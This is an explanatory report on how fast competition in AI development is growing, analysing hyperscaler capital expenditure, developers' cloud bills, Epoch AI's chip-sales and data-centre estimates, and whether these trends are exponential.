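# The growth of competition in AI development to 2031, and whether it is exponential

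## What is being measured, and what "exponential" means

Competition in AI development is the rivalry among companies, and increasingly among governments, to build the most capable AI systems. The best-known competitors include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in the United States and Alibaba in China. Training an advanced model takes very large numbers of specialised chips, which need buildings, electricity and money, so outsiders can follow much of the contest through company accounts, chip shipments and lists of released models. People often call the growth of this competition exponential. The word has an exact meaning, and whether it fits depends on what one counts and over which years, which here are 2027 to 2031.

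### Three quantities that can part ways

Competition can grow in money spent, in computing power ("compute") used and in the number of developers taking part. Suppose ten companies each spend $1 billion on AI in one year. Four years later, six have dropped out and the other four spend $50 billion each. Total spending has risen twentyfold, from $10 billion to $200 billion, while the number of competitors has fallen by more than half. Someone who counts rivals would conclude that competition had shrunk, while the chief executive of a surviving company, using the word in a different sense, would probably say it was fiercer than ever.

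Spending and compute can also grow at different rates. The compute a company buys equals the dollars it spends multiplied by the compute each dollar buys (price-performance). If spending doubles and price-performance rises by 50%, compute triples. If a chip shortage raises prices, spending can double while compute hardly grows.

The compute used to train a single model can grow at yet another rate, because a developer can use a larger share of its chips for one training run, or train for longer. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, attributes growth in training compute to more chips working in parallel, longer training and better chips.

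The measures used here leave out how good the models are, even though that is what the competitors are competing over, because of problems with the scales for measuring it. Lewis (2026) argued in *General capability* that a claim such as "AI is improving exponentially" needs units of equal size, so that one more unit always means the same amount of improvement, and that no measure of AI capability has them. An exponential claim also needs a scale with a true zero. Celsius lacks one, so 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. Dollars, arithmetic operations and companies all have equal units and a true zero, so it makes sense to say that any of them has doubled.

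### Units

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money a company spends on long-lived assets. For AI, these are mostly servers and chips, their buildings, and power and cooling equipment. Companies count capex differently. According to a trade guide, *Over $700 Billion for 2026*, Amazon reports the cash it pays out, while Microsoft and Meta include finance leases (long rentals that accountants treat much like purchases), and Alphabet, Google's parent, does not say how it treats leases. Any total for the four companies is therefore approximate.

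Capex also leaves out salaries, electricity bills and rented computing time. A developer that rents all its computers can spend heavily and report little capex. Spending on chips is an even narrower measure because it omits the servers, networks and buildings around them.

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, on decimal numbers. Training compute is the total number of these operations that go into one model. For advanced models, the totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten. A chip that performs 10^15 (a thousand trillion) operations a second would take 10^11 seconds, or about 3,200 years, to perform 10^26 operations. A hundred thousand such chips, working together without losses, would take just under twelve days.

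FLOP measures how much computation has been done. Comparing collections of chips requires a measure of speed, and chips differ a good deal, so analysts convert them into a common unit, the H100-equivalent, named after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations (calculations on small, low-precision numbers) by the H100's rate, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's peak rate, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. These rates come from specification sheets, and chips in use can fall well short of them.

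Data centres are often described by their electricity demand instead, in megawatts (millions of watts) or gigawatts (billions). Epoch AI equates a gigawatt with the needs of roughly a million US homes. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* gives 80,000 households per 100 megawatts, or 800,000 per gigawatt, so the comparison is accurate to one significant figure at best. It matters more whether the figure refers to the chips or to the whole site. A data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, because servers, networks and cooling also need electricity. "A gigawatt of chips" therefore means about twice as much computing power as "a gigawatt data centre".

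### Hyperscalers and frontier developers

A hyperscaler is a company that runs data centres at the largest scale. Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Market Tracker* describes a small group of companies with global networks of massive data centres, and its leading names include Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle, Alibaba and Tencent. The Congressional Research Service repeats an industry rule of thumb that a single hyperscale site has at least 5,000 servers, at least 10,000 square feet and more than 100 megawatts. Two totals for "hyperscaler capex" can differ without either being wrong, because some cover four companies and others cover more.

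A frontier developer is a company whose models are at or near the best available. Some frontier developers, such as Google, are also hyperscalers. Others train their models largely on rented computers, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* separates the compute a developer uses from the compute it owns. Adding the chips a hyperscaler owns to the chips a developer rents from it would count the rented chips twice.

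"At or near the best" is a matter of judgement, so lawmakers have set compute thresholds, which are fixed amounts of training computation. California's SB 53, reproduced in the AGORA database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. Anyone who has trained such a model, or has started to, is a frontier developer. A "large" frontier developer also had revenues above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 operations, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) pointed out.

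A training-compute threshold makes models easy to count, but it does not always identify the frontier. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. A single model above that threshold makes its developer a frontier developer under the California law, but a count of such models would miss most of what Anthropic, one of the leading companies, released that year.

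The California law also requires a state department to review these definitions every year, starting by January 2027, and to recommend changes. If the definitions change, a count of frontier developers based on them could jump or drop between 2027 and 2031 even if no company enters or leaves the field.

### Stock and flow

The stock of computing power is everything installed so far, and the flow is what companies add in a given quarter or year. If a company owns 100,000 H100-equivalents and adds 100,000 in each of the next three years, its flow stays constant while its stock grows to 200,000, 300,000 and then 400,000.

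If the additions instead double each year, from 200,000 to 400,000 to 800,000, the stock climbs from 100,000 to 300,000, 700,000 and then 1.5 million. If the company then halves its purchases, to 400,000, its suppliers face a slump, but its stock still grows by 27 per cent, to 1.9 million. Reports of collapsing chip orders and record computing power could therefore both be true of the same year.

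Capex and Epoch AI's quarterly estimates of chip sales are both flows. The running total of those sales approximates the stock of chips, but it still counts retired chips and may include delivered chips that have not yet been switched on. The number of models ever trained above a threshold is also cumulative, so it can only rise, even if the number of developers still competing falls.

### Exponential growth and doubling time

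A quantity grows exponentially if it multiplies by the same factor in every equal period. In symbols,

x(t) = x(0)·g^t

where x(0) is the starting amount, t is the time in years and g is the yearly factor. A factor of 1.6 means growth of 60 per cent a year, and a factor of 2.5 means growth of 150 per cent. On a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies by a fixed amount instead of adding one, exponential growth makes a straight line.

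The doubling time T is the time after which g^T = 2. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

T = ln 2 / ln g

where ln is the natural logarithm. With g = 2.5 this is 0.693 / 0.916, or 0.76 years, which is about nine months. With g = 5 it is 0.693 / 1.609, or 0.43 years, about 5.2 months. Epoch AI's dashboard shows the same pairs of figures in its estimates of how fast compute is growing. It also offers a third way of writing them, in orders of magnitude (powers of ten) a year: a factor of 2.5 is 0.40 of an order of magnitude and a factor of 5 is 0.70. All three notations describe one rate, though "doubling every nine months" may sound more dramatic to some ears than "0.40".

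Modest differences in the yearly growth factor become very large over five years. A factor of 1.6 multiplies the starting amount by about 10, a factor of 2.5 by about 98, and a factor of 5 by 3,125. A forecaster who expects a factor of 2.5 when the true factor is 2 will therefore predict a rise of about 98-fold when the actual rise is 32-fold.

The total growth also depends on where the counting starts. There are five yearly steps from the end of 2026 to the end of 2031, but only four between the yearly totals for 2027 and 2031. With growth of 2.5 times a year, four steps give a factor of 39.

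These multiples are easier to imagine for operations or dollars than for companies. If the number of frontier developers multiplied by 2.5 each year, five would become 488 after five years. Counts that small also change in large steps, since losing one company out of five is a 20 per cent fall.

### Growth that is fast, accelerating or sub-exponential

In everyday speech, "exponential" often just means "fast". The invented series below, each covering five years, show how much the meanings differ.

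| Kind of growth | Series | Yearly increases | Yearly factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 100, 400, 700, 1,000, 1,300 | 300, 300, 300, 300 | 4.00, 1.75, 1.43, 1.30 |
| Accelerating | 100, 110, 130, 170, 250 | 10, 20, 40, 80 | 1.10, 1.18, 1.31, 1.47 |
| Exponential | 100, 110, 121, 133.1, 146.4 | 10, 11, 12.1, 13.3 | 1.10, 1.10, 1.10, 1.10 |
| Sub-exponential | 100, 300, 600, 1,000, 1,500 | 200, 300, 400, 500 | 3.00, 2.00, 1.67, 1.50 |

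The exponential series is the slowest of the four. Growth accelerates when each increase is larger than the one before, but accelerating growth is not necessarily exponential. The accelerating series here grows faster than an exponential because its growth factor also rises. The sub-exponential series also adds more every year, but its growth factor falls, so it bends downwards on a logarithmic scale. The "fast" series is sub-exponential by the same test. Sub-exponential growth is the most likely to mislead readers of business news, because each year's spending can set a record by a wider margin than the last while the growth factor falls.

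Epidemiologists have a formula that can be used to work out how much a slight departure from exponential growth matters. *Is it growing exponentially fast?* (Chowell and Viboud, 2016) models outbreaks with the equation C′ = r·C^p, where C is the number of cases so far, C′ is the rate at which new ones appear, r is a growth rate and p lies between 0 and 1. Growth is exponential at p = 1, linear at p = 0 and sub-exponential in between.

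Some of the paper's simulations began with one case and used an r of 0.4 a day and a p of 0.96, slightly below the exponential value of 1. Those values give about 18,000 cases after 30 days, compared with about 163,000 if p is exactly 1. The same arithmetic applies to anything that compounds, though these simulations covered short disease outbreaks, not AI investment.

### The logistic curve

Nothing grows exponentially for ever, and the standard model of growth that runs into a limit is the logistic curve, which Pierre Verhulst devised in the nineteenth century to describe populations. Its equation is

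y′(t) = k·(1 − y(t)/L)·y(t)

Here y is the quantity, y′ is its rate of growth, k is the growth rate y would have if nothing held it back, and L is the ceiling. Ecologists call L the carrying capacity, which the OpenStax calculus textbook defines as the largest population an environment can sustain indefinitely. For AI, L might be the power that grids can supply to data centres, or the number of developers that customers can support.

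While y is tiny compared with L, the term in brackets is almost exactly 1 and the equation reduces to y′ = k·y, the equation for exponential growth. As y rises the term shrinks, and at y = L it reaches zero and growth stops. The curve is steepest at y = L/2, the inflection point, after which the yearly increases begin to fall.

A quantity that starts at 10 and doubles every year reaches 20, 40 and 80 after one, two and three years. If it would double every year without constraints but follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1,000, it reaches about 19.8, 38.8 and 74.8. Measurements accurate only to within 10 per cent could not distinguish the two curves over those three years. By year five, the logistic curve is at 244 and the exponential at 320. By year ten, the logistic curve has reached 912 and is nearly flat, while the exponential has passed 10,000.

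A logistic curve is sub-exponential from the start because its yearly growth factor is always falling, though early on the fall is too small to see. A straight stretch on a logarithmic chart is therefore weak evidence about where a ceiling lies. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) showed that early data determine the growth rate well but barely constrain the ceiling.

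## Company accounts: how much has been spent

The public record of spending is better than that of computing power, because listed companies publish their capital expenditure every quarter. *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, a chart from the American investment firm Vanguard, gives yearly totals from 2020. The last two columns below are calculated from its figures.

| Year | Capex, $ billion | Increase, $ billion | Growth factor |
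|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 97 | | |
| 2021 | 131 | 34 | 1.35 |
| 2022 | 159 | 28 | 1.21 |
| 2023 | 154 | −5 | 0.97 |
| 2024 | 241 | 87 | 1.56 |
| 2025 | 416 | 175 | 1.73 |
| 2026 | 777 | 361 | 1.87 |

Spending rose eightfold in six years, an average factor of 1.41 a year, or one doubling every two years. Growth was uneven, though. At a constant factor of 1.41, spending would have reached $274 billion in 2023, but the companies spent $154 billion, slightly less than the year before. Since then spending has grown faster than exponentially, with the annual factor rising every year and the doubling time shortening from about 19 months to about 13.

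The acceleration is slight, though. Growth by a constant factor of 1.72 a year would also have taken spending from $154 billion in 2023 to $777 billion in 2026, with $264 billion in 2024 and $453 billion in 2025. The actual totals for 2024 and 2025 were 9 and 8 per cent lower, so a straight line on a logarithmic chart fits all four years to within 10 per cent. Epoch AI wrote in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) that hyperscaler capex was growing at a fairly steady 70 per cent a year and that it expected similar growth in 2026. Several companies have since raised their spending plans. The choice of starting year matters more than the acceleration, because counting from 2022 instead of the dip in 2023 lowers the average annual factor from 1.72 to 1.49.

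### The latest results

Vanguard labels its 2026 figure "actual", but the year is not over, so part of it must be an estimate. As a check, the figures below compare the most recent quarterly results of four of the companies with the previous year's, in billions of dollars. The quarter is July to September, except for Oracle, where it is June to August.

| Company | Latest quarter | A year earlier | Growth factor |
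|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 75.9 | 34.2 | 2.22 |
| Microsoft | 45.2 | 34.9 | 1.30 |
| Meta | 34.9 | 19.4 | 1.80 |
| Oracle | 28.5 | 8.5 | 3.35 |
| All four | 184.5 | 97.0 | 1.90 |

Amazon's latest quarterly figure comes from 鲍's *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (2026), an account of the company's call with investors, and the earlier one from CRN's *Amazon Q3 Results* (2025). Asianet Newsable's *AMZN Stock Drops 7% As AI Spending Soars Past Expectations* (2026) gives a higher figure for the latest quarter, more than $77 billion, probably because it does not subtract incentives and the proceeds of equipment sales. The twelve-month cash-flow figures in Amazon's earnings release (2026) imply net purchases of $210.7 billion in the year to September 2026, 1.82 times the previous year's $115.9 billion. The quarterly figure grew by a larger factor, 2.22, so Amazon's spending sped up during the year.

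Meta (2026) reported $34.91 billion for the quarter and narrowed its full-year forecast to between $135 billion and $145 billion. *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) gives the year-earlier figure. *How Will Oracle's Heavy AI Spending Shape the Stock's Cash Flow Trend?* (Sawalka, 2026) gives Oracle's two figures. They agree with the company's own release (Oracle, 2026), in which operations brought in $23 billion but capex left the company about $5 billion short for the quarter.

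Alphabet's capital expenditure was $51.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to ABC Color's newspaper report *Alphabet gana 200.855 millones de dólares en nueve meses* (2026). Reuters' *Alphabet hikes capex again after earnings beat on strong ad, cloud demand* (2025) gave $52.5 billion for all of 2024 and a company forecast of $91 billion to $93 billion for 2025. For 2026 Alphabet expects $195 billion to $205 billion, a range it left unchanged in October, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter* (2026). At the midpoints of these forecasts, spending grows by a factor of about 1.75 in 2025 and about 2.2 in 2026.

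Microsoft spent less than the $50 billion it had projected for the quarter. CNA's *Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears* reports that the company blamed late deliveries of outside capacity and said its plans had not changed. Microsoft spent $118.1 billion in the first nine months of 2026. *微软最新财报出炉* (陆, 2026) reports that the company forecast in July that it would spend $175 billion for the year, and that it now expects to spend about $170 billion.

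The five companies together spent about $236 billion in their latest quarters. A Barron's analysis, republished by Mint (2026), put their spending in the first half of the year at $330 billion. If the two sums are comparable, the companies had spent about $566 billion by the end of September. The 2026 growth factor in Vanguard's series would fall below the 1.73 of 2025 only if the year's total stayed under $718 billion, which would require spending in the final quarter to drop by more than a third, to about $152 billion. Microsoft expects to spend more in that quarter than in the previous one. The growth factor has almost certainly risen again, at least in dollars.

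### Why published totals differ

Microsoft's spending including finance leases grew by 30 per cent, the slowest growth in the table. The cash it paid for property and equipment doubled to $39.4 billion, from $19.4 billion a year earlier in Sawalka's comparison. According to 财联社's *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026), Microsoft explained the gap between the two measures by saying that it receives some equipment in one quarter and pays for it in another, and that finance leases made up a smaller share of the total.

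Microsoft's purchases also shifted towards short-lived assets, mainly processors, which made up about three quarters of its capex in the quarter, up from half in the same quarter a year earlier. Spending on these assets nearly doubled, from about $17 billion to about $34 billion, while total capex grew by less than a third.

The same problem affects Oracle's plans. Sawalka reported expected capex of $90 billion to $95 billion for the fiscal year ending in May 2027, while finanzen.at's *Oracle Reports Thursday. Its Capital Budget Is More Than Twice the Cash* (2026) gave a figure of about $70 billion in cash. Part of the difference is probably equipment that Oracle does not pay for up front. In its investor-day announcement, Oracle (2026) listed financing from suppliers, prepayments and hardware that customers provide as ways to reduce the cash it needs.

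Differences between companies' fiscal years also distort the totals. Microsoft's *FY27 Q1*, the company's release for July to September 2026, counts those months as the first quarter of fiscal 2027. Adding Microsoft's fiscal 2026 to Amazon's calendar 2026 therefore combines periods that start six months apart. When spending grows by 87 per cent a year, moving the twelve-month window back by six months lowers the total by about 27 per cent.

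Published totals for 2026 range from $758 billion to $957 billion. The lowest is a consensus of analysts' estimates for Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, which Bloomberg compiled and the bank JPMorgan used in a report summarised by 莊 (2026) on the Taiwanese news site 鉅亨網. In that series, the total rises from $149 billion in 2023 to $224 billion in 2024, $379 billion in 2025 and $758 billion in 2026, with growth factors of 1.50, 1.69 and 2.00. Gerut reported figures of $404 billion for 2025 and $790 billion for 2026 from Visible Alpha, a service that collects analysts' estimates.

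The $957 billion figure comes from the market research firm TrendForce, as reported in Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. TrendForce covers nine companies, the same five American ones plus ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu of China, and expects their combined capex to rise by 106 per cent. The gap between $957 billion and the other totals can't be assumed to be Chinese spending, because TrendForce may also count the American companies differently.

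Bloomberg's consensus figure looks too low for calendar 2026. The midpoints of the latest forecasts from Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta add up to $730 billion. That leaves $28 billion for Oracle's whole year, about what Oracle spent in a single quarter. The consensus figure either predates the increases that companies announced in July or counts some fiscal years as calendar years.

Vanguard does not name the companies in its total, so nobody can fully reconcile it with the others. The sources agree more closely on growth than on amounts. The highest total for 2026 exceeds the lowest by 26 per cent, but the year's growth factor is between 1.87 and 2.06 in all four series. In the two series that go back to 2023, the growth factor rises each year.

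### How much of the rise is price

Part of the growth in spending in 2026 came from higher component prices. In the spring, Meta raised its forecast for the year from $115–135 billion to $125–145 billion. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, attributed most of the increase to component costs, especially memory, according to Infocom (2026), a Greek technology publication. Between February and July, Amazon raised its planned spending from $200 billion to $220 billion, according to *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026). Asianet Newsable linked that increase to a shortage of memory chips. Microsoft has also mentioned higher memory and storage costs but has not given a figure.

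Amazon and Meta together spent $200 billion in 2025 and expect to spend about $360 billion in 2026, an increase by a factor of 1.80. If higher prices explain all of the $30 billion that the two companies added in these revisions, the factor without the price rises would be roughly 1.65. The true factor could be higher, because some of the $30 billion probably pays for extra equipment, or lower, because the original budgets may already have allowed for more expensive components.

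Price rises on this scale would cancel the acceleration in Vanguard's series. The $30 billion is 8 per cent of what the two companies expect to spend. Taking 8 per cent off Vanguard's total for 2026 leaves about $715 billion and lowers the growth factor from 1.87 to 1.72, the same as in 2025 to within rounding. Some acceleration would remain in the Bloomberg series, where the factor rose from 1.69 to 2.00. Spending in dollars has therefore grown faster than exponentially since 2023, but the amount of equipment it bought may have grown at a steady or nearly steady rate.

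### What the AI developers pay

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power. OpenAI spent about $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, according to media reports that Epoch AI cited. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026, about three times as much. Anthropic's bill was reportedly just over 40 per cent of OpenAI's in both 2024 and 2025, or about $7 billion in 2025. It was about $3 billion for the first quarter of 2026 and reportedly about $6 billion for the second. If quarterly spending stayed at that level for the rest of the year, Anthropic's bill for 2026 would be about $21 billion, also about three times the previous year's.

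The two leading independent developers are thus increasing their spending on computing considerably faster than the hyperscalers are increasing capex. The evidence for the developers is thinner, consisting of press reports, one executive's statement of a plan and only two years of data. Some of the increase may also reflect higher prices. Epoch AI noted that the cost of renting a chip for an hour had risen by about 30 per cent in 2026. If that applied to OpenAI's entire bill, three times the money would buy about 2.4 times the chip-hours. The true effect is probably smaller, because developers often rent under long contracts. The price rise may also have been brief. The rental index for Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips that 莊 described fell from about $5 an hour in early 2024 to about $2 at the end of 2025, recovered to nearly $3 in April and May 2026, and dropped again from June.

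Adding these bills to hyperscaler capex would count the rented chips twice. The bills also cover only one year's use of a chip, while capex records the full price of a chip that will work for several years. This is one reason the two developers' combined bill of roughly $23 billion in 2025 was so much smaller than hyperscaler capex of $416 billion.

Investors' money pays for part of the computing, and some of the investors are hyperscalers. Amazon recorded a pre-tax gain of $9.5 billion on its Anthropic holdings in the third quarter of 2025. Alphabet also owns a stake in Anthropic, and Microsoft owns one in OpenAI. When Amazon invests in Anthropic and Anthropic rents Amazon's chips, a dollar of private funding can become a dollar of Amazon's revenue and help to pay for more capex. Private funding is also a poor measure of yearly spending because developers raise it in large, irregular rounds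 and may spend one round over several years. In addition, xAI, which builds the Grok models, is now part of the rocket company SpaceX, so money from its parent would not count as a funding round.

### What the accounts leave out

No hyperscaler publishes the share of its capex that goes into developing frontier models. D'Innocenzio pointed out that Amazon's $220 billion also covers robots and satellites. Google says about half of its computing power for machine learning goes to its cloud business, which rents chips to outside customers and runs Google's own Gemini models for companies. Meta uses many of its chips to choose which posts and advertisements people see. Epoch AI tentatively estimated that the five developers with the most computing power used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Even that share includes answering users' questions as well as research and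 training.

The accounts also do not show which competitor a data centre serves. Amazon listed OpenAI and Meta among the customers that signed new cloud agreements in the third quarter of 2026. Some of Amazon's capex therefore funds its rivals' models, and Meta can use more computing power than its own capex pays for.

This mixture of purposes can even hide whether the growth rate of AI spending is rising or falling. If, for illustration, the companies in Vanguard's series had kept spending 2020's total of $97 billion on ordinary business each year and everything above that on AI, their AI spending would have been $57 billion in 2023, then $144 billion, $319 billion and $680 billion in the next three years. It would have grown by factors of 2.5, 2.2 and 2.1, which is sub-exponential, even though the growth factor for total spending rises throughout. The real split was surely less tidy. In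 2023, total capex fell slightly while, according to Epoch AI, Nvidia's AI-related sales more than quadrupled, so hyperscalers may well have been cutting other spending to make room for AI chips.

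## Estimates of computing power from chips, data centres and training runs

Counting chips avoids one of the problems with capex, because specialised AI chips have few other uses. But most chipmakers do not say how many they sell, so the figures are estimates. The most detailed estimates come from a single group, Epoch AI, so a mistake in its methods could affect several trends at once.

### Counting chips

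Epoch AI estimates how many chips Nvidia has sold from the company's revenue. Nvidia reports its revenue from AI computing equipment every quarter, and the total was $38.9 billion in the year to January 2024 and $102.3 billion in the year after. Epoch AI divides this revenue among chip models, relying mostly on what Nvidia's executives tell investors, and then divides each model's share by its average price. An H100 sold for roughly $25,000 to $32,000 in 2024, so $28 billion of revenue from H100s would mean about a million chips. Epoch AI then uses each chip's rated speed to convert the counts into H100-equivalents.

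Epoch AI's model of Nvidia's chip shipments puts their total computing power about 7 per cent below the total implied by figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. According to Huang, by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of the H100's generation, called Hopper, and 3 million of the next generation, Blackwell, outside China. The model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. A Blackwell chip counts as about 2.5 H100s, so Huang's figures amount to 11.5 million H100-equivalents and the model's to 10.7 million.

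The evidence for other chipmakers is thinner. Epoch AI estimates sales of Google's TPU chips from the revenue of Broadcom, which arranges their manufacture. Its figures for Amazon rest mainly on one company disclosure, and those for Huawei on analysts' reports. Most of its 90 per cent intervals extend by a factor of about 1.5 on either side of the central estimate, and it has least confidence in the Amazon figures.

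Estimated growth rates are more reliable than estimated totals, because an estimate that is 20 per cent too high in every quarter still grows at the right rate. The growth rate is wrong only if the percentage error changes over time.

### From 6 times a year to 2.5

In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew about sixfold, as ChatGPT and GPT-4 sharply increased demand for H100 chips. Epoch AI's January 2026 estimate of the growth rate was higher, at a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022, with a 90 per cent interval of 2.7 to 4.1, which excludes 2.5.

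The two results are compatible. The January figure is the slope of a single straight line fitted to every quarter since early 2022 on a logarithmic scale, so it averages the surge of 2023 with slower growth before and after. One year of growth by a factor of 6 and two years by a factor of 2.5 each multiply the starting amount by 37.5, the same as three years by a factor of about 3.35 each. The interval shows the uncertainty in the slope, assuming that a single line is the right shape.

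The January data also cover more companies from 2024, when figures for AMD, Amazon and Huawei begin. These three account for about a quarter of the computing power sold in the first three months of that year, so some of the apparent growth from 2023 to 2024 comes from wider coverage. Epoch AI expected this to make little difference to the growth rate. Even if the three had always had the same share, which is unlikely, leaving them out before 2024 would have raised the yearly growth factor by only about a tenth.

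Growth since the start of 2023 has been sub-exponential, because the growth factor fell from 6 to 2.5. Since 2024 it has been roughly exponential. Epoch AI sees some evidence of further slowing, but it is not statistically significant, so chance variation between quarters could explain it. The slowdown may also be a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had recently started shipping its next chips, called Rubin, but had booked no revenue from them by the end of its July quarter.

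This does not show that growth is steady either. With only about ten quarters of data, a slow decline in the growth factor, say from 2.8 to 2.3, would probably be too small to detect. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs had doubled in one quarter, to 2 million H100-equivalents. That suggests no slowdown, but it covers only one supplier and one quarter.

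H100-equivalents may also understate growth in what chips can do, because they leave out memory, software and the connections between chips. Epoch AI calculated that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power by the usual measure grew 2.6-fold.

### Money and better chips

Epoch AI estimates that price-performance, the computing power a dollar buys, improved by 49 per cent a year from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, after adjusting for inflation. Dividing 2.5 by 1.49 gives the growth in spending:

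2.5 ≈ 1.7 × 1.49

On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for about 57 per cent of the growth in computing power and better price-performance for 43 per cent. The factor of 1.7 for annual growth in spending is inferred, and it could be anywhere from 1.5 to 1.8, because the 90 per cent interval for improvement in price-performance runs from 36 to 66 per cent a year. It agrees with two other figures. Epoch AI's estimates of spending on chips add up to about $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025, a factor of 1.63, and hyperscaler capex has been growing at about 70 per cent a year.

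Neither part has grown steadily, as the yearly factors calculated from Epoch AI's figures show.

| | 2023 to 2024 | 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI chips | 3.10 | 1.63 |
| Computing power per dollar | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| Computing power sold | 3.8 | 3.1 |

In 2024 spending on chips tripled, but each dollar bought only slightly more computing power. In 2025 spending grew much more slowly, but Blackwell chips were better value, which made up most of the difference. Both products in the bottom row are higher than the trend of 2.5. The first still includes much of the 2023 surge, and the second stops at the end of 2025, whereas the trend continues into 2026. Either growth slowed in 2026 or Epoch AI has revised its estimates.

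Price-performance improves in steps, when buyers move to a new generation of chips. It hardly changed until the middle of 2024 and then roughly doubled in a year. Over a longer period the steps average out. Nvidia's GB300, released in 2025, is about 200 times as fast as its P100 and costs about 5.5 times as much, after inflation, as the P100 did in 2016. A dollar therefore buys about 37 times as much computing power, which again works out at 49 per cent a year over the nine years.

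If spending on chips stopped growing in 2027 but price-performance kept improving by 49 per cent a year, the computing power sold each year would still rise sevenfold in five years. If the computing power sold instead grew by a factor of 2.5 each year, it would rise 98-fold over the same period. The 49 per cent figure may be too high for the most recent chips, because the price-performance data end in 2025, before component shortages pushed up prices in 2026.

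### The largest data centres

Training a very large model requires many chips working together, so the size of the largest data centres is another measure of competition. Epoch AI estimates their size from satellite images and building permits. Its *AI data centers* database lists 86 sites, which Epoch AI believes hold about 44 per cent of the world's AI computing power.

Epoch AI found that the record for computing power at one site had doubled every seven months since August 2024, a factor of 3.3 a year. The record for electrical power doubled every ten months over about the same period, a factor of 2.3 a year. Computing power grew faster because newer chips do more computing per watt. Data centre growth therefore looks slower when measured in gigawatts than in H100-equivalents.

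The largest known AI data centre in August 2024 was a Google site with 80,000 H100-equivalents. By May 2026 it was Meta's Prometheus, with 760,000. The lead changed hands seven times in between, among Google, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. By November SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis was the largest, with 1.5 million, according to Epoch AI. Chinese companies are well behind. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 per cent of the computing power of Colossus 2.

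Records are a noisy measure because they depend on a few construction projects. Still, the seven-month doubling looks faster than the earlier pace. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covered more than 500 systems built from 2019 to 2025, found that the performance of the leading ones doubled every nine months.

Current building plans imply slower growth. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to hold the record in January 2028, with 3.7 million H100-equivalents. Growth from 1.5 million to 3.7 million in fourteen months would mean doubling about every eleven months. A gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build, so a project not yet spotted is unlikely to overtake Hyperion by then. However, owners could install better chips than planned, and construction could run late.

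### How much each developer uses

OpenAI is the only frontier developer to have published its computing capacity over several years. It had about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts these figures into 103,000, 386,000 and 1.74 million H100-equivalents. Over those two years, its electrical power grew about 9.5-fold and its computing power about 17-fold.

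To make the conversion, Epoch AI assumes that the capacity OpenAI added each year contained the same mixture of chips that Nvidia had sold a few months earlier. It then divides the added power by the power each kind of chip needs, including its share of the server's power. A GB200, a Blackwell chip, needs about 1.4 times as much power as an H100 and does 2.5 times as much computing, so a gigawatt added in 2025 provided much more computing power than a gigawatt added in 2023.

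A figure rounded to 0.2 gigawatts could be anything from 0.15 to 0.25, so OpenAI's power may have grown by anywhere from 7 to 13 times over the two years. It is also unclear whether OpenAI meant the power of the computing equipment alone or of entire sites. Epoch AI puts the chance that it meant the equipment alone at 90 per cent.

Epoch AI also tried a second method, which divides OpenAI's cloud bill by the price of renting chips. It gives 1.64 million for the end of 2025, which is close to the first method's result, but 506,000 instead of 386,000 for the end of 2024. OpenAI's computing power therefore grew by a factor of 4.5 in 2025 according to the first method and 3.2 according to the second.

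Epoch AI's estimates for five developers at the end of 2025, in millions of H100-equivalents, are as follows.

| Developer | Central estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

The Anthropic figure comes from a memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, told its own investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts. That would be about three quarters of OpenAI's capacity, although Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was only 42 per cent of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips, a burst of growth late in the year or a mistake in the memo could explain the mismatch. For Google and Meta, the share of chips used for frontier AI is harder to estimate than the total number. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind's share of Google's computing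 power is between a third and two thirds.

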